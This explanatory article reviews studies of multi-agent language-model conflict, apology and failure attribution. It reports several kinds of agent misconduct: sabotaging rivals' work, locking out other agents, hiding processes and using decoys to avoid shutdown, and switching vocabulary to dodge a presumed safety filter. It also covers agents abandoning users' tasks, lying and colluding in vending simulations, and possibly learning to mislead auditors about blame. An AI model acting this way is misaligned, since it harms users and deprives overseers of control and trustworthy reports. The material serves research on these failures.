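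GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised mainly when they were responsible. When the prompt also described one earlier round, they were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. The difference was only 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large 3 was 11 points *less* likely to apologise after exploiting its partner. When the prompt left out the earlier round, Mistral apologised every time its partner had exploited it, and both copies of the model then defected in all 30 of those trials.

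An apology predicted cooperation from only some models. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in 73 per cent of trials when it apologised and 41 per cent when it did not. After both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49 per cent of trials with an apology and 94 per cent without one.

Apologising did not add to an agent's penalty in this experiment, so in a second one an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty. An agent that had exploited its partner had a penalty of 0 and its partner had 10, so taking over 5 would make them equal. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had exploited its partner.

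| Model | Trials with compensation | Average transfer | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Claude's pairs reached mutual cooperation more often when the apology came without compensation, in 9 of 16 trials. Even an admission of fault that comes with payment can therefore be a poor predictor of what an agent does next. The result doesn't show that paying did any harm, because the agents chose for themselves whether to pay.

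The stated reasons were no more reliable. After exploiting a partner, all four models often said they were apologising to repair trust. When Claude gave this reason, both sides cooperated about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent for Mistral. Some mismatches may reflect confusion rather than insincerity. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate by choosing option A, which actually meant defecting.

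Children, like language models, can show a gap between judgement and behaviour. In the mining game, they blamed the robber for their losses and still thought less of the mine. An engineer who reads an agent's account of a failure, or asks a model to find the fault in a team's records, may take the account as a sign of what the agent will do next. On this evidence, that inference is safe only after someone has compared what the particular model says with what it does in that situation.

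These studies also don't show whether an agent's stated judgement affects its later behaviour, because the agents chose their own verdicts and apologies. An experimenter could test this by writing the judgement into the agent's record, blaming the agent in half of the trials and its partner in the other half. If the agent's next moves were the same in both halves, the judgement would have had no effect on them.

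## Language-model agents in conflict over shared work

An agent that can run commands on a shared computer can act as soon as it blames another agent, by undoing that agent's work or shutting it out. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment on this, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use.

### Three agents and one program

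In each episode, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language, so at most one could succeed. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged everyone else's, more aggressively as time went on. They disabled other agents' accounts, set up programs that kept shutting down the others' processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. With three agents present, this disguise could make the victim wrongly blame the third agent.

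Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to carry on.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for instance by standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

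Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many of these agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the agents made peace. A high truce rate therefore does not mean that a model rarely attacked. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving anything, and that more capable models can use force sooner.

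A truce may not suit the users who instructed the agents either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned the task their user had set.

### The right cause and the wrong intent

The agents' error was hostile attribution rather than scapegoating. Each agent correctly identified the other two as the cause of its trouble, since its version of the program would have stayed in place without them, but it wrongly assumed they meant to obstruct it. They were trying to finish their own assignments, and the obstruction was a side effect.

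The accusation can soon become true, because an agent that loses its access and retaliates is now obstructing the first agent on purpose. The result resembles a tit-for-tat feud, except that it starts with ordinary work instead of an accidental defection.

An invented example shows how an agent could become confident of something false. Suppose saboteurs are a tenth as common as innocent agents with conflicting assignments, and both are equally likely to overwrite other agents' work. After one overwrite, the chance that the other agent is a saboteur is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. The agent whose work was overwritten locks the other out anyway, and the other fights back twice. If the first agent thinks that saboteurs fight back 90 per cent of the time and innocent agents 10 per cent, its estimate rises to 47 per cent after one counter-attack and 89 per cent after two. But an innocent agent that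 has just lost its access may be as likely to fight back as a saboteur. If so, the counter-attacks are not evidence of sabotage, and the estimate should stay at 9 per cent.

The replacement program would have been better evidence, because an agent with a conflicting assignment has to build a working version in another language and a saboteur doesn't.

Agents can also easily obstruct one another without meaning to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began sending requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent whose jobs kept failing could correctly blame the others, but would be wrong to suspect malice.

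The agents in the main experiment also tended to overlook the role of whoever gave them three incompatible assignments. That party contributed to the loss as surely as the agents did, since compatible assignments would have prevented it. Li and colleagues found something similar in their written accounts of failures, where models blamed human users far less often than they blamed other agents.

#### Was the sabotage blame or gain?

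Locking the others out was a quick way to finish the assignment, so an agent had a reason to do it even if it had no opinion about their motives. Presumed hostility may therefore not have caused the sabotage. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still weighed it against an endless contest that would leave the program unusable. It was reasoning about what it would gain, and it seems to have doubted that the others were enemies.

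The truces suggest that blame mattered too, because agents stopped fighting once they understood the others' instructions. But learning those instructions could also have persuaded an agent that only a human could settle the conflict, whether or not it had blamed the others. Researchers could test this better by telling half the agents at the start that their rivals had legitimate assignments that conflicted with theirs. If those agents sabotaged as much as the rest, the attacks would be mostly a means of completing their own assignments. If they sabotaged less, belief in the others' hostility would probably account for the difference.

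Other Claude models under-report malice when they rate the motives of a character in a story. The agents in this experiment had to infer motives from damage to their own work, so how charitably a model judges a fictional character is a poor guide to how it will behave in a dispute.

#### A conflict that began by mistake

Mythos 5 agents also came into conflict in a setting that nobody had designed for it. Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes Anthropic's account of agents working on maths problems. A fault sometimes placed several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by disguising their processes or launching decoys.

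Some of these agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was stopping their processes because of particular words in their reasoning, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary. This could not have helped, because other agents were stopping the processes. Anthropic reported only one instance of this, but it shows that an agent can fail to recognize that other agents are responsible even when it is shutting down other agents itself.

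### When the accused agent is guilty

In a small experiment described in *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, the blogger computationalphilosopher had six agents work together on a study of random networks. The agents ran a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. In six of the eleven runs, Agent F had private instructions to distort the data and the report. In the other five, it had no private instructions.

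When the team detected a distortion, it first objected and asked for a correction. In one run, the coordinator then ordered a fix, F kept refusing, and the team left F's data out and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator wrote a program to reverse F's changes automatically, F wrote one to reverse everyone else's changes, and each side then tried to outdo the other's code.

The team was right that F had corrupted the study in these cases, but F had no evident intent to do so. The briefing presented the distortions as scientific standards and warned F not to trust its colleagues. The experimenter had to trick the model because it had refused direct requests to commit scientific fraud.

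Some teams missed the damage. When F analysed the results, the auditor noticed an undocumented change to the numbers. F documented the change, and the auditor then approved the corrupted figures. When F was the auditor, it altered the other agents' code, redid its changes whenever they undid them, and left corrupted data at the end.

These agents began with objections, whereas Anthropic's quickly turned to sabotage. They also knew one another's roles, shared a log and had a written specification that showed which side was right. Any of these could explain the difference, but so could the different model and task, and eleven runs are too few to separate the explanations. Counting how often the team accused an innocent colleague in the runs without a saboteur could provide a useful comparison.

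Anthropic also tested whether agents notice a liar. One agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. An agent can therefore be too trusting of false reports and too suspicious of an obstruction, so general advice to be more or less suspicious would correct one error but worsen the other.

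### Killing for food

In the conflicts over shared programs, an attack could be a response to damage. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* removes most of that ambiguity. Two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Waiting uses 1 unit per step, moving uses 2, and an agent that runs out dies. Either agent can give energy to the other, or kill it and take its energy.

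*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* reports that GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt also contained the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". The published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 8 per cent of the time.

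Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of its trials with the ordinary prompt and in none with the game sentence. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of its six trials with the ordinary prompt.

The study interprets GPT-4o's response to the game sentence as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. It might equally show that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. Either way, the agents attacked for gain. The victim had not caused the shortage, and the agents said they attacked because they needed energy. One told its victim that there were "no hard feelings". It had already been attacked, so retaliation may have played some part, but it still described attacking as its best chance of survival. An experimenter could test whether gain was the motive by letting agents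 kill without receiving the victim's energy.

#### Striking first

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a society of hunter-gatherers using agents running on GPT-5-mini. The prompts gave each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents cared about their families. Reciprocal agents cared about those who shared their concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Each run began with two agents of each type.

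In the four runs with scarce resources, selfish agents occasionally attacked other selfish agents that had not yet harmed them. They reasoned that another selfish agent would never help or share food and was therefore a deadly competitor. Kin-focused agents also struck first against selfish agents. Reciprocal agents survived to the last step in three of these runs, universal agents in two, selfish agents in one, and kin-focused agents in none.

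These attacks did not follow a loss, so they were instrumental, although the expected gain depended on predicting how the rival would behave. Agents could easily predict this because they could see one another's moral type. The experiment is weak evidence about what language models do unprompted, since the selfish agents had instructions to care only about themselves.

When Zhou and colleagues hid the moral types, agents had to infer them from behaviour. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and stopped cooperating with it. This is closer to the errors of blame seen elsewhere, because the misjudged agent had done nothing wrong.

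### What competitive training adds

None of these experiments changed how the models were trained. The closest thing to a comparison of different training comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. In a related version, Vending-Bench Arena, models compete with one another.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the Arena. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (2026) attributes such misconduct partly to training. Training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently made it more dishonest, so Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

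According to Anderson, the bad conduct then disappeared. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that while Opus 4.8 showed no deception or attempts to gain power like those of earlier Claude models, it still joined price cartels, though less often.

The change also made the model worse at business. At the highest effort setting, the final balance fell from $10,937 with Opus 4.7 to $2,992 with Opus 4.8, and at a lower setting it fell from $7,971 to $5,787. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals. An agent that had learned to expect hostility was better protected against real cheats, much as a strict punishment threshold in a repeated game catches more exploiters.

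The comparison is between two successive models, which may differ in other ways. Anthropic also removed the business training and the training against hostile agents together, so the result does not show which caused the harm. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models with only the first kind of training, only the second, both, and neither.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud. In TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. The count does not show whether Opus 5 broke them for profit or because a rival had cheated first. It is also unclear whether these later models had received training like that of Opus 4.7.

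Agents can turn on one another even without the competitive training that Anthropic removed. Opus 4.8, for example, was one of the models that sabotaged their rivals in the experiment with conflicting languages. A strong drive to complete their task may be enough, and Anderson expects that as training strengthens this drive, subtler mistakes in instructions will start conflicts.

Anderson also warns about training that rewards each member of a team for its apparent contribution. Agents could learn to claim unearned credit, or to hide how they did their work so that others could not take credit for it. The same reward would give an agent a reason to make a colleague look responsible for a failure, which would make the team's records of what went wrong less reliable.

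## Tracing failures in teams of AI agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its engineers usually have a record of the run and need to know what to repair. Failure attribution means using that record to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This applies the counterfactual test for blame to one step at a time. Judges usually apply the test by reading the record, without rerunning the task.

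*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The misreading was the decisive step, even though the failure became visible only at the end.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. It contains failure logs from 127 systems, labelled with the agent and step that caused each failure. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

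The score for naming the right agent is less impressive than it looks, partly because most teams in the automatically generated part of the benchmark have only three agents. In the 121 cases that one later study used, a random guess would be right about 36 per cent of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can also name the right agent for the wrong mistake, because one agent may act at many steps.

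Which agent is responsible also depends on the definition of responsibility. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Under the rule in Who&When, the research agent is responsible, because correcting the invention would have saved the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Its expert annotators often disagreed at first, even when they applied the same rule. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

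### What raised the scores in 2026

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read, so an agent that ignored a warning can look the same as one that never received it. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and included each agent's inputs, instructions and tools. When they hid this extra information, their judge found the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. With the full record, those figures rose to 66 and 30 per cent.

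They then let the judge check possible faulty steps by rerunning the system from them. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and barely changed accuracy in identifying the responsible agent. In all these tests, the judge was also given the correct answer to the team's task. Without that answer, the best average accuracy was 60.6 per cent for agents and 27.6 per cent for steps.

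Replay should help more than this, since it comes closest to the definition of a decisive step. But the judge must still pick the right step as a candidate before it can test it. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) also object in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so different replays may point to different culprits.

The table compares the 2025 result with some of the best from 2026. The tests differ, so the rows are not a strict ranking.

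| Source | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | Their own 220 failures | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | Who&When, part of the automatically generated teams | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built teams | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
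| Guo and colleagues | Planted errors in one hand-built system | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Xia and colleagues had three evaluators re-examine a judge's first verdict, then trained the judge on the results. Their percentages are the best scores among several models and correspond to 29 and 16 of only 42 test cases.

BLADE, the method of Guo, Long and Zhang, examines handoffs by estimating which earlier information each decision relied on and then checking whether the agent used it faithfully. Tracing the information gave mixed results, while checking how agents used it added 2.4 to 3.4 points on each of the four sets of failures used to test this step. But the model behind BLADE already found 24.1 and 50.0 per cent of the decisive steps in the two parts of Who&When just by reading the whole record, so much of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better models.

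The high scores in the last row come from tests with planted errors. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the wording of a single step can reveal a planted error. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors by reading one step at a time, without comparing steps.

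On another benchmark, a similar classifier scored 66 per cent on planted errors, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.1, but on natural failures it scored 20 per cent to GPT-4.1's 55. Results on natural failures are therefore the better guide to how a judge would do in practice.

### Agents that audit one another

The agents that did the work can also act as judges. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent review its own conduct and that of the other agents, then vote privately on who was at fault. One test used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one planted fault. The votes identified the agent at fault in 67 to 85 per cent of trials, depending on the model, while a single judge running the same model did so in 33 to 54 per cent. On natural failures from Who&When, the votes were right in 48 to 55 per cent of cases and the single judge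 in 31 to 41 per cent.

These gains required 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two settings where the researchers measured total token use. The comparison may also favour the agents, because the vote count used the true number of culprits while the single judge returned its own list.

Letting the trading agents read one another's reviews before voting reduced the accuracy of their verdicts by 49 points with two of the three models. Most reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in the records, a data feed that gave the firm's Fundamentals Analyst financial results from the future. Many agents kept their own suspect and named the analyst as well.

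Suppose seven of the twelve agents vote for the true culprit and five vote for nobody. If all twelve then add a vote for the analyst, it beats the culprit by twelve votes to seven, even though all seven still vote for the culprit. By the working test, the analyst is a scapegoat, since the group blames it for a failure it did not cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the shared reviews led agents to look for what seemed odd instead of what caused the failure. In the two settings without such a conspicuous bystander, agents also voted alike more often after sharing, but accuracy changed little.

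### An auditor that reads only reports

Companies that share a task may be unwilling to share their full records. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated this situation with a supply chain of six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, distribution and retail in turn. Arslan planted one defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record, in half of the episodes, equally often at each of the first five links. Each of these episodes had a matching episode without the defect.

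Each agent filed a report on whether it had noticed an anomaly, what kind, which step it suspected and why. Agents could not read one another's reports. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini in one version of the chain and on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other. A different model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as auditor and tried to identify the link where the defect had entered.

Arslan began by testing the prediction that telling agents they shared responsibility would suppress warnings more as the number of companies grew. The results did not support it. The main findings about the auditor come from exploratory analyses, which Arslan followed with two replications using methods fixed in advance.

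The auditor mostly passed accusations on rather than checking them. For clean episodes, Arslan told the auditor there might be no defect. When all six agents had stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 episodes. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of episodes with the GPT chain and 62.6 per cent with the Claude chain. The Claude figure rests on 281 episodes, because that chain raised few false alarms. When there was a defect, the auditor named someone in only about 40 per cent of episodes with either chain.

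The wording of the auditor's instructions also affected its findings. When an earlier version of the instructions stated that there was a defect, the auditor reported one in 62.3 and 83.3 per cent of the clean episodes where every agent had been silent.

#### Deleting one clause

To see how the agents' suspicions affected the auditor, Arslan removed the clause in each report that gave the suspected origin and kept the agent's observations. The table shows how often the auditor found the true origin of a real defect, including when it read the original documents instead of the reports.

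| Chain and its suggestions | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no agent named the true origin | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT, an agent named the true origin | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude, no agent named the true origin | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude, an agent named the true origin | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The auditor scored 4.1 per cent, while random guessing among the five possible links would score 20 per cent, so a lack of evidence alone can't explain its result. The agents' wrong suggestions drew it away from the answer. When it had full reports, it chose an agent's proposed link in 95 per cent of episodes.

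Deleting the clause therefore raises accuracy when the agents are wrong about the origin and lowers it when they are right. For the GPT chain, the gain is 41.2 points and the loss is 14.7, so deletion raises average accuracy if the agents miss the true origin more than 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2) = 26 per cent of the time. For the Claude chain, the threshold is 25 per cent. The GPT agents missed the origin in 59.5 per cent of episodes and the Claude agents in about 27 per cent.

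Overall accuracy rose from 26.0 to 35.5 per cent with the GPT chain but only from 63.2 to 63.5 per cent with the Claude chain. The GPT gain is smaller than the rates in the table imply, so the overall figures may cover a different set of episodes.

Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had the same weakness. Deleting the clause raised their accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points when the agents were wrong. In a second setting, where six vendors produced software, the original auditor gained 47.7 and 61.1 points, with no reliable loss when the agents were right. Arslan attributes this to the other evidence in the software reports, which was strong enough to locate the defect. Arslan proposes keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can draw its own conclusions from the observations.

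### A habit of blaming the first link

The GPT agents' suggestions were poor partly because the agents gave the same answer nearly every time. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95 per cent of its attributions, although Arslan had placed only a fifth of the defects there. It blamed the first link for 88 per cent of missing final release checks, almost as often as for missing material certificates (96 per cent), where that guess might seem more reasonable. Agents could leave the suspected origin blank, but did so in at most 0.3 per cent of their warnings.

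Each wrong accusation against the first company meets the working test for scapegoating, because that company contributed nothing to the defect. But the pattern is little evidence of a bias against that particular company, since the model seems to have a fixed habit of blaming whichever company is in the first position.

An experimenter could move the company to another place in the chain to test whether the model habitually blames the first position or blames the company in particular. Arslan did not report this test, but the blame hardly varied with the defect's true position or the missing document, which suggests a habit.

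In the trading firm, the single judge often blamed the Fundamentals Analyst wrongly, naming it in 36 to 68 of the 85 trials per model where something else was at fault. With one model, the judge gave almost the same answer in every trial, whatever the fault. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the records were too long for the judge and that the odd data feed made the analyst an easy default. The voting agents, by contrast, usually identified the culprit until they read one another's reviews.

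In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the single judge almost never traced a fault to the doctor who opened the case, which was nearly the opposite of GPT-4.1 Mini's tendency. It usually blamed someone later or found no fault. Xia and colleagues also found that judges often blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a task, when earlier mistakes first become visible. A general rule to distrust accusations against the first agent would therefore make some judges worse.

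#### Apparent self-excuse

Arslan's agents also seemed less likely to blame their own company, as actor-observer asymmetry would predict. With six companies, the GPT agents correctly traced 6.1 per cent of defects that began in their own company and 37.2 per cent of those that began elsewhere. For the Claude agents, the figures were 18.5 and 63.8 per cent.

The difference disappeared when Arslan accounted for how far each agent was from the defect and where in the chain the defect lay. An agent at the faulty link finds the defect already in its incoming documents, so it has reason to look for the cause further up the chain. When one company owned all six links, so no agent could protect its company by blaming another, accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent depending on position. At the same positions, accuracy was nearly the same with three companies as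 with one.

An agent's tendency to blame others in a real log is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone compares that agent with others that had the same view of the problem. The results of experiments in which models judged the same failure from two assigned roles still hold, since those experiments kept the failure constant.

### When verdicts become rewards

Developers can use verdicts about fault to train the judge that produces them, or to reward and penalise the agents in the team. Experiments provide evidence about the judge.

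Xu and Gao trained small models as judges to find planted errors in runs of an agent that plays text games. The method of planting errors left every later step without the agent's written reasoning, so the last step with any reasoning was nearly always the faulty one. The trained judges found 99.7 to 100 per cent of the errors, 41 points more than GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, and all their wrong answers were steps after the true error. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points. Training had taught the judges to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and this was not apparent from their near-perfect scores on the original runs.

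A score that gives partial credit can also reward bad judgement. On a benchmark where several agents may be at fault, accusing every agent got 49.2 per cent on such a score, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 per cent. But this strategy identified the exact set of culprits in only 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. A judge trained to maximise the partial-credit score would have little incentive to avoid blaming agents that were not at fault.

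Xia and colleagues trained a judge on the evaluator models' verdicts and explanations, and it did better than a version trained directly on the benchmark's correct answers. They think it learned more from the explanations than it could have from the answers alone.

The effect on the agents is more speculative, because none of these experiments rewarded agents according to a judge's verdict. A hypothetical example shows the likely problem. Suppose each of six agents causes two failures in every 100 tasks, and the judge always blames the first agent, which loses 1 point for each failure. The first agent loses 12 points and could avoid losing only 2 of them by working perfectly. The other five lose nothing, so the penalty gives them no reason to be careful.

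Agents could also learn to influence the auditor. In Arslan's GPT chain, wrong suggestions in the reports cut the auditor's chance of finding the true origin from 45.2 to 4.1 per cent. If an agent lost reward only when the auditor caught it, it could avoid most penalties by casting suspicion elsewhere in its report, as long as no other agent named it. Trial-and-error training could then make misleading reports more common, even if no agent set out to deceive, because those reports would be followed by fewer penalties. Arslan's agents had no such incentive.

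An agent might gain a similar advantage by hiding its work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the judge found far fewer decisive steps when the records omitted what the agents had read. They removed this information for the whole team, so the experiment does not show how much a single agent would gain by leaving out its own work. Anderson warns that, under the same incentives, agents could learn to claim credit they had not earned.

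A reward based on replay would be harder to manipulate because it wouldn't rely on the agent's account. The designer would rerun the task with one agent's step replaced and compare the results, much as a difference reward does. This takes far more computation, and one objection is that changing a step can alter everything after it.

To test the conjecture directly, an experimenter could train two identical teams, rewarding one for finished tasks and the other for each agent's judged contribution. The experimenter would plant defects at known links before and after training, and count how often the agents' reports named the true origin. If the reports became less accurate only in the team rewarded for judged contributions, the reward would be the likely cause.
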